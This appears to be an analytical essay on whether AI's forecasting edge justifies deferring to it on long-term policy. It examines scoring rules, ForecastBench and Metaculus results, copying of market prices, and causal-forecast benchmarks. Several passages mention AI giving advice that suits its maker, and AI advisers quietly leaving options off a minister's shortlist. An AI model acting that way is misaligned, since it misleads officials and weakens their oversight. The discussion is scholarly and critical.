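# Whether AI's analytic advantage justifies deferring to it on long-term policy

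## The argument for deferring and the steps for judging it

A long-term policy is a public decision whose main effects fall decades or more after a government makes it. Examples include sea defences, pension systems and stores for nuclear waste. Such decisions depend heavily on forecasts and computer models, and AI systems now match or beat skilled people at some forecasting and analysis tasks. Some writers conclude that governments should rely on AI for these decisions, and a few would let AI make the decisions itself. Critics answer that the choices depend on values, which forecasts cannot provide, or that being correct does not entitle anyone to rule.

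An AI system has an *analytic advantage* when it judges what is or will be the case more accurately than the people who would otherwise judge it. *Deference* means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, in place of one's own judgement. Treating the answer as *advice* means weighing it with other reasons before deciding. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, recommends roughly this approach even for very reliable systems. A *handoff* gives AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions.

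### The argument in premises

The case for deferring runs like this:

1. AI systems predict and model long-term problems better than people do.
2. Better predictions and models give better decisions.
3. Authority over a decision should go to whoever decides best.
4. So people should defer to AI on long-term policy.

The argument resembles an older one for rule by the wise, which the political philosopher Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, broke into three tenets: claims about what a society ought to do are often true or false, a few people know these truths much better than the rest, and their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power. The AI version starts from a weaker claim, because an analytic advantage concerns only what will happen, not what ought to happen. It therefore also needs the premise that better prediction gives better decisions. This premise is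 easy to grant too quickly because it holds in ordinary cases where the goal is not in doubt, as when a farmer uses a better rain forecast to pick a better day to cut hay.

Whether AI predicts and models better than humans is an empirical question that takes more than one test to answer. Researchers can compare AI and human forecasts on questions whose answers later become known. A good record on those questions may not carry over to questions decades away, or to causal forecasts, which predict the difference an action would make. A system could forecast next year's inflation very accurately and still be poor at predicting what a pension reform will have done by 2070. Models of economies, societies and the climate need separate testing, because a model can fit past data closely and still be wrong about a policy that nobody has tried.

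Moving from prediction to decision requires a different test, because a decision also depends on value judgements about what matters and how much. Someone has to separate the questions of fact from the questions of value, then ask whether an AI can handle the questions of value. Some critics hold that values grow out of bodily and cultural life, which an AI lacks. A defender can reply that the AI only needs to know people's values, not share them, and researchers can test how well it knows them.

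The case for deferring also depends on whether the AI is trustworthy, because its forecasts improve decisions only if it reports them honestly. That depends partly on alignment, the degree to which a system pursues the aims it is meant to pursue. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate the company that makes it and gets an answer that suits the company. The official might well doubt the answer, however capable the system is.

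The claim that authority should go to the best decider concerns legitimacy rather than accuracy. Legitimacy is the standing that makes a decision binding on those who disagree with it. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) states the objection to this claim: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A reader who finds this objection decisive has rejected the argument for deferring but still has the same reasons to want good forecasts.

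Even if every premise holds, "defer" is still vague because it leaves open how much weight to give the AI's answer relative to other evidence and which parts of the decision people should keep.

### Why long-term policy invites the argument

People argue for deferring to AI on long-term policy, but not on pothole repair, partly because feedback on long-term policy comes so slowly. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by the Dutch public works and water agency Rijkswaterstaat, builders finished the storm gates near Rotterdam in 1997, and the barrier first closed in 2007. *Modelling storm surges and forecast effects*, a paper on the barrier's design, lists a closing frequency below once in ten years among the goals. CGI, which built the control software, estimates that proving its reliability by tests alone would have taken at least 2,000 years. Officials cannot learn much when results are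 so rare, so a system trained on far more history than one career contains looks attractive. But the shortage of outcomes is a problem for AI too, because nobody has a record of how its hundred-year forecasts turned out.

Long-term policies also affect several systems at once. Closing the Rotterdam barrier protects the city from flooding but also blocks ships from the port, which CGI says costs millions of euros. The designers allowed for one closure every five years after half a century, including the effect of 25 centimetres of sea-level rise. Anyone judging such a scheme has to consider tides, rivers, trade and settlement together. The usual tool is a *system model*, a computer model of many interacting parts. An analytic advantage would help in building and checking such models.

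The most familiar reason is short electoral terms, which are said to make politicians avoid policies whose costs come before the next election and whose benefits come after it. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies and found mixed evidence for this. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. Yet a nearby election did not make Canadian local politicians reluctant to invest in infrastructure, and members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election. A secure hold on office seems to make long-term investment easier, though Ogami found exceptions.

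Voters get some of the blame. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about 15 dollars of later damage. However, 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, reports that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation. These findings could both be true, since people may want preparation but forget about it when they vote. But if the only problem is that legislators misjudge their voters, a good survey would help them without requiring anyone to give up authority.

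Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, found little sign that citizens discount distant benefits out of plain impatience. Much of the bias towards the present came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work as described and whether later governments would stick to it. Better forecasts might ease doubts about whether a policy will work, but they would not bind later governments to it.

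Finally, many of the people a long-term policy will affect have not been born, so they cannot vote, campaign or protest. Harris's *Summary: Longtermist institutional reform* describes proposals by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill to address this with new human institutions, including research institutes inside government and a futures assembly. Others think AI could help because it has no seat to defend. Even if that is true, an AI has no more contact with the unborn than a minister does, and somebody still has to decide how much their interests count.

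Slow feedback and complex systems create problems of knowledge, which good advice could fix. Electoral pressure and the absence of future people create problems of motive or representation, and these tempt people to take the decision away from humans. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, identifies three obstacles that a long-term investment must overcome in a democracy: electoral risk, the difficulty of prediction, and limited institutional capacity. An analytic advantage would help directly with prediction but only indirectly with the other two.

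### The sea barrier

An invented case illustrates the checks. A country can build a sea barrier now for 10 billion. If a flood comes 100 years from now, the barrier would prevent a loss of 100 billion. Officials estimate the chance of that flood at 0.6, while the AI's estimate is 0.8. The case leaves out maintenance, smaller floods and the possibility that the gates jam, to keep the focus on the disagreement about the flood's probability.

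The officials who make the estimate will not live to see the outcome, and even a witness in year 100 would learn little from that one event about which estimate was better. A flood would be only a third more likely on the AI's estimate (0.8) than on the officials' (0.6), and a dry year would be twice as likely on the officials' estimate (0.4) as on the AI's (0.2).

Whether to build also depends on how a loss in a century compares with money today, what else 10 billion could buy, and who pays. A minister can therefore defer in two separate ways. She can *defer on the facts*, by taking 0.8 as the chance of the flood because the AI produced it, or *defer on the decision*, by building because the AI's answer was "build". She can do the first without the second. She can also, less sensibly, sign the construction order without having looked at the probability.

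### Degrees of reliance

Between ignoring an AI and obeying it lie several arrangements, and people who argue about "letting AI decide" often have different ones in mind.

At the low end, the AI supplies data. Oxford Martin School's *Seeing the wood for the trees* gives the example of Jetson, a platform the UN Refugee Agency has been developing to predict displacement. The AI gives advice when its output includes a view on the question itself. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how judges already use AI this way to infer what legislators intended.

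The AI sets the default when its answer stands unless a person changes it. The same essay discusses an American programme in which AI helps apply federal health-coverage policy to treatment requests. If the software's finding decides a request unless somebody objects, the software has set the default. The essay also points out that the same technology could serve a different objective, such as approving necessary care faster, so the default reflects a policy that somebody chose.

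Next, the AI decides and acts, but people can veto it. The Maeslant Barrier works much like this, although its control system is purpose-built software rather than a modern AI model. Rijkswaterstaat states that the gates close automatically when the predicted water level passes three metres above the Dutch reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, while a team stands by to intervene. CGI's explanation is a small version of the argument for deferring. The company says that people fail once in every 1,000 decisions, but the barrier could tolerate only one wrong decision to stay open in 100,000, so the ministry judged it safer to let a computer decide. This is a vendor's account, and it names no study for the human error rate.

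The example offers limited support for deferring to AI on long-term policy, because the computer's task is so narrow. The Dutch government decided in 1989 to build the barrier, and the conditions for closing it were fixed in advance. During a storm, the computer mostly has to answer the factual question of how high the water will rise. That is a much smaller role than deciding whether Rotterdam should have a barrier.

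At the far end the AI decides alone. For high-stakes policy this is so far a proposal, the one that Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends. In the invented case the five degrees would look like this:

| Degree of reliance | The AI's part | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies data | Processes tide and storm records | Estimate the risk and decide |
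| Gives advice | Estimates 0.8 and recommends building | Weigh this with the officials' 0.6 and other reasons |
| Sets the default | Puts the barrier into the draft budget | Approve the item, or change it |
| Decides subject to a veto | Orders construction | Halt the order if they object |
| Decides alone | Orders construction | Nothing, unless they can take the authority back |

Calling an AI an adviser can understate its influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that AI intermediaries can keep some options from ever reaching the people in charge. Suppose an AI draws up a minister's shortlist of policies and leaves out moving coastal towns inland. Officially she has only taken advice, but she never considered one of the main alternatives.

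### The main positions

Bentham's Bulldog holds that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Shulman, in the 80,000 Hours interview, expects governments to benefit greatly from AI advisers, provided that people can verify the advice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts using AI-aided collective judgements to improve public understanding but rejects making them binding. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* argues that a society must authorise certain decisions itself to remain autonomous. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, opposes rule by AI, even one more likely to be correct than any human group, because a people needs the chance to build its own record of moral achievement. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*,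 argues that existing theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly equal cognitive abilities, and that some of the theories' requirements fail when they do not. Those who tie values to bodily and cultural life doubt that an AI could make the necessary value judgements at all.

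## Comparing AI and human forecasts

The argument for deferring to AI starts from the claim that it predicts better than people do. Testing this requires AI and people to forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcomes, without seeing each other's answers, and to be scored by a rule that rewards honest probabilities. The test also requires more questions than most people expect.

### How to score a forecast

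The usual measure is the Brier score. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the score for one forecast as (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

If the officials and the AI in the sea barrier case were instead forecasting whether a flood would come this winter, someone could check their forecasts against what happened.

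| Outcome | Officials (0.6) | AI (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| No flood | 0.36 | 0.64 |

If the true chance is 0.8, the AI's forecast is exactly right, but the officials get the better score one winter in five. Over many such winters, the AI would average 0.16 and the officials 0.20. That lead of 0.04 is small next to the swing in any single winter. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out luck, after about 64 independent questions of this kind.

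The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A rule based on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, because someone who believed 0.8 would do best to say 1.

Calibration is a separate check. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Language models tend to be too cautious, giving probabilities too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes models giving about 60% to events whose true chance is nearer 85%. A statistical correction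 that pushes forecasts away from 50% fixes much of this.

Squared probabilities are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100% on the index, and always answering 0.5 scores 50%. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in March 2026, superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9%. Someone who gave a probability of 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that did not would score 70.6%, so the index is not the percentage of answers that were right. The institute's post claimed that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, until a reader pointed out that for a single question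 it simply measures the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome. The institute accepted the correction. The mistake does not affect rankings, because both measures put forecasters in the same order.

### ForecastBench

The institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI forecasters with a baseline set by superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events.

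The comparison relies on limited human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Their score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions. AI systems have answered newer questions since then, so the humans and the AI systems have not answered the same set of questions. To make the scores comparable, the institute adjusts them for question difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by how far the market price was from the outcome.

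The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led with a p-value of 0.41, while two xAI entries had 0.16 and 0.15 and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate. A value of 0.41 gives no reason to think they differ but does not prove they are equal, and 0.14 is weaker support for parity than "indistinguishable" suggests. Cassi's system also became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In March, the institute's trend line had projected parity for May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028, so the result came early but within the range.

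The institute cautioned that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also noted that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results from it seem to be public yet.

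Leaderboard scores from different dates are also not directly comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI at 75.8. By August, Dominus found the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts were fixed in 2024, but their score fell by 4.7 points because the benchmark converts scores to the index using the average difficulty of all its market questions, which had risen.

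### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison. Each season it gives ten professional forecasters some of the same questions it gives AI forecasting programs, or bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compares the two teams.

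The table gives the bot team's average score per question on Metaculus's scale, where zero means a draw and a negative score means the Pros did better. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
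| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros in the first four contests, then nearly caught up. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common, and the 95% confidence interval for the margin between them was −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The overall margin was even smaller in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935.

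Individual results favour the humans a little more. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer four did.

The Metaculus Cup of September 2026 is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, which point to a near tie. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the Cup for the first time and that other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. But entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such placings as closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests.

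In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions. There is good evidence that they equal top humans, but the evidence that they beat them still comes mostly from the Cup and the top of one leaderboard.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, first objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores they are compared with date from 2024. The Metaculus contests address most of this objection because the Pros make new forecasts every season. Good Judgment cited those contests in July, writing that the Pros had won them all "by a large margin", but the spring and summer 2026 results have made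 that claim out of date. A new ForecastBench round would still help, since Metaculus's Pros are a different group from the superforecasters in the benchmark.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas its own teams argue and revise. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the test favours humans, because it compares one AI system with the median of a whole crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The human score therefore includes the benefit of averaging, though not of discussion. Metaculus likewise builds its Pro team by combining individual forecasts. Good Judgment's objection still stands, because neither contest shows how AI would fare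 against a team that debates a question and keeps revising its answer.

The questions in these contests may also give AI an advantage. Good Judgment notes that the "market questions" included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which could largely be informed by a database. Its clients bring problems with far less data. Metaculus covers a wide range of subjects, including geopolitics, law and public health, so the bots' results there do not depend on sports statistics, but a typical spring question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the quarter. The bots scored 3.47 on questions with numerical answers, ahead of the Pros, but −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. This is consistent with AI doing best where data are plentiful, but there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns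 against reading much into these scores. The contests' questions also resolve within months, not decades.

### Copying the market price

The most serious objection is that an AI could score well without forecasting. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due, and an entrant could submit that estimate as its own forecast. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

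Dominus calculated that, on the August 2026 leaderboard, an entrant that copied every market price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools and elaborate set-ups of the competing systems, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still lower than if they had copied it.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price in the prompt, which is slightly too harsh because the scoring rule compares each forecast with the price on the day the forecast was due, ten days after the price in the prompt. The entries do better against the older price, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard still scored no better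 than they would have by copying it.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters clearly beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to read these two results without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning works for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard. Still, Cassi's score of 76.6 is well above what copying the supplied price would earn, so copying alone does not explain the score.

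The human forecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right". A forecast can also be close to the price without being copied from it, particularly on the half of market questions priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would agree.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information the market lacks. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two beat the market alone, which could not happen if the system only repeated prices. Most of the testing used past events, but a smaller live trial had similar results.

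According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. This is what one would expect if Good Judgment's objection is right, but the Federal Reserve sets rates only about eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions. When an event happens, a 90% forecast has a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast, and differences that small are weak evidence over so few decisions.

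A forecasting system that owes its record to copying market prices would have little to offer a government on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular estuary will flood in the 2120s.

### Where the advantage comes from

AI that only matches superforecasters can still have an analytic advantage, because the alternative is usually the judgment of civil servants and ministers. Research by Mellers and colleagues from 2015, cited in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If AI has matched superforecasters on questions like these, it has probably surpassed most of the people who advise governments on them.

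Much of AI's strength in forecasting comes from how widely it reads. Telling the Future reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for clues to the Pope's travel plans for another. AI is also fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five. The Hindustan Times puts the price of such a forecast at a few dollars, while a superforecaster team can take a week and charge more than $10,000.

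The same speed lets AI calculate what people estimate by feel. A good forecast often starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Telling the Future argues that human forecasters often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long, and that an AI can ground nearly every step in historical rates. On this view, AI has worse judgement than people but needs less of it. That seems plausible for elections and oil prices, which have long records. It is less reassuring for an untried policy, which may have no good base rate.

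Developers can also improve a system by backtesting it on past events. They give it only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with the outcome, change the instructions and run it again. Humans cannot repeat a forecast in this way, since they would remember the outcome. But backtesting easily goes wrong because the answer may already be in the model's training data or appear in a search result. Alur and colleagues built a separate process to detect such leaks.

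It isn't clear how much the more elaborate systems improve forecasts. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the September Cup, told the Hindustan Times that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help indefinitely either. In the summer contest against the Pros, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the best ten's score of −0.26.

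### What a buyer should ask to see

Governments already buy these forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government. An official considering such a service should ask for a dated list of every forecast the system made before the event, including the bad ones. A backtest, which scores the system on past events, is a poor substitute because the buyer would have to trust that no information about the outcomes had leaked to the system.

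The buyer also needs to see how the AI, capable people and, where there was a market, the market price scored on the same questions. The seller should say whether the system could see that price and how well it does without it. The results should come with confidence intervals and a calibration table showing, for example, how often events the AI gave an 80% chance happened. The number of versions the seller tried before choosing this one also matters. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

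One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This result is hard to dismiss, but trading profits are weaker evidence than they look because newspapers don't profile the traders who lost money.

Finally, a good overall average can hide a subject on which the system forecasts badly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, even while doing well on other subjects. A ministry buying flood forecasts should therefore ask for the seller's record on floods, or on the most similar subject available. A record of only 30 resolved forecasts is too short to distinguish reliably between a forecaster who correctly gives a probability of 0.8 and one who gives 0.6.

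## Checking long-range forecasts and forecasts of what a policy will do

A good record on forecasting contest questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can guide policy decades ahead. The questions resolve within months, and most are about what will happen, not what difference a policy would make.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A *plain forecast* gives P(damage), the chance of an event such as serious flood damage on a particular coast this century. A *conditional forecast* gives P(damage | barrier), the chance of that damage given that the country builds a barrier. A *causal forecast* predicts how much building the barrier would itself change that chance. It compares P(damage | do(barrier)) with P(damage | do(no barrier)), where "do" means that someone sets the policy regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it.

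Conditional and causal forecasts can point in opposite directions. Suppose the sea is equally likely to rise fast or slowly. Without a barrier, the chance of serious damage is 80% if it rises fast and 10% if it rises slowly, and a barrier halves the risk in both cases. The government checks tide gauges before deciding whether to build, so it has a 90% chance of building if the sea rises fast and a 10% chance if it rises slowly. The plain forecast of serious damage is about 27%, and the other forecasts are as follows.

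| Chance of serious damage | Barrier | No barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 36.5% | 17% |
| Causal forecast | 22.5% | 45% |

Both conditional forecasts are correct, and someone who bet on them would do well. But a minister who took them as advice would conclude that barriers double the risk of damage, when in fact they halve it. A fast-rising sea makes both the barrier and the damage more likely, so the fact that the country has built a barrier is evidence that the sea is rising fast.

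Real AI forecasts can mislead in the same way. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a possible American law to pause the training of frontier AI models. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if the law passed by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that a government so opposed to the idea would pass it only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. Someone who saw only the 62% and 8% figures would think the pause made disaster about eight times more likely, but the forecast did not attribute the added risk to the law.

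One remedy is to ask about each value of the common cause separately. If the sea rises fast, the barrier cuts the risk from 80% to 40%, and the paradox disappears. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. The answer will still be misleading if the list of variables omits an important common cause, and it can be misleading if the list includes something the policy changes. For example, a barrier may encourage people to settle behind it, and comparing only futures with the same coastal population would leave out that effect. At least one company already tries something like this, but no one has studied how well it works.

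FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. It tells its AI to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. The company says this works when a specific person decides, supplies the context, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. A grant-maker's decision meets these conditions, but a pension reform mostly doesn't, because a parliament passes it after years of bargaining and the next parliament can amend it. FutureSearch also gives no measured record for its causal forecasts and cites the underlying forecaster's record instead. It bases its claim that the causal forecasts are as good as a great human adviser's on reading the AI's reasoning.

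### Tests in replayed games

Causal forecasts, which predict what a policy will do, are hard to check because a country either adopts the policy or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. AI has had trouble even with conditional forecasts, which predict how likely one event is if another happens. According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on plain questions, apparently because the systems didn't fully understand the concept. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person.

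The institute measures causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from both versions. Lee, Merrill and Karger reported the first results in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026). AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted events up to turn 270. In two small pilots, the researchers gave a civilisation 500 gold or switched its government to a republic. On average, knowing about the change brought the forecasts of all nine models closer to what happened in the altered game.

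A further trial with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. When the model forecast the effects of becoming a republic, its Brier score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The score stayed close to its usual 0.169 when the researchers replaced the change with a meaningless condition, so the model was evidently responding to the change of government, but badly. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, not a full test.

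A larger test followed in October 2026. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven kinds of change, affecting things like treasuries, cities and the attitudes of civilisations towards each other. They also made placebo changes, which were too small or irrelevant to matter, and reran each game unchanged for comparison. The eleven AI models they tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that made good plain forecasts did not consistently make good causal ones. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they were poor at predicting its size, which the benchmark scores like this:

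Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

An exact prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. Predicting a gain of 25 when the real gain is 10 scores −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. They overreacted, shifting their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes.

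Chance explains only part of this. Replays differ at random, so even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game could score only about 0.39. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, which suggests that the other models lacked knowledge of how the game works.

Policy decisions depend on the size of an effect as well as its direction. Officials can tell without an AI that a sea barrier reduces flooding, but whether it is worth 10 billion depends on how much damage it prevents, and the models got that kind of estimate wrong. Officials could borrow the placebo test by asking an AI how renaming the flood agency would affect flood damage. If it predicts a large fall, they should doubt its other estimates too.

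Freeciv has fixed rules and computer-run players, while real people change their behaviour in response to a policy, often in ways its designers did not expect. AI would probably not find causal forecasts easier in the real world than in the game, though it could draw on past experiments for some well-studied policies.

### Human forecasts over 25 years

The record of human long-range forecasting is poor, partly because it is so sparse. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more and found little it could use. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. The available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

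Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. Few exercises compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the trend, to show how hard the questions were. Often nobody planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

The best exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In both years the forecasters judged how likely 21 countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 they also judged the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose these slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and left out easy cases such as whether Iceland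 would become a nuclear power.

| Average Brier score, all three horizons | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in proliferation clearly did better than other forecasters, and even beat a benchmark that used hindsight to give every country the true average rate of proliferation. Specialists in borders had no advantage over non-specialists, and everyone's errors grew with time about 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation.

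*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by the same team (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues), measured how well forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Scores for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Over 25 years, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75% of going nuclear, compared with 51% to 54% from the other forecasters. The specialists also gave Iran 52%.

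Tetlock and colleagues accept the commentator Treisman's explanation that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious. To build a nuclear bomb, for example, a state needs the technical means and leaders who think the benefits outweigh the sanctions, and specialists can check for both. Expertise helps less with forecasting border changes, because borders change in many different ways and few people are experts on Sudan, Ukraine and Kosovo at once.

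The study is small, however. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were proliferation specialists. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The five cases of proliferation at 25 years came from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted once for 1988 and once for 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that if Iran had built a bomb and prompted its neighbours to do the same, the specialists' advantage would have vanished quickly.

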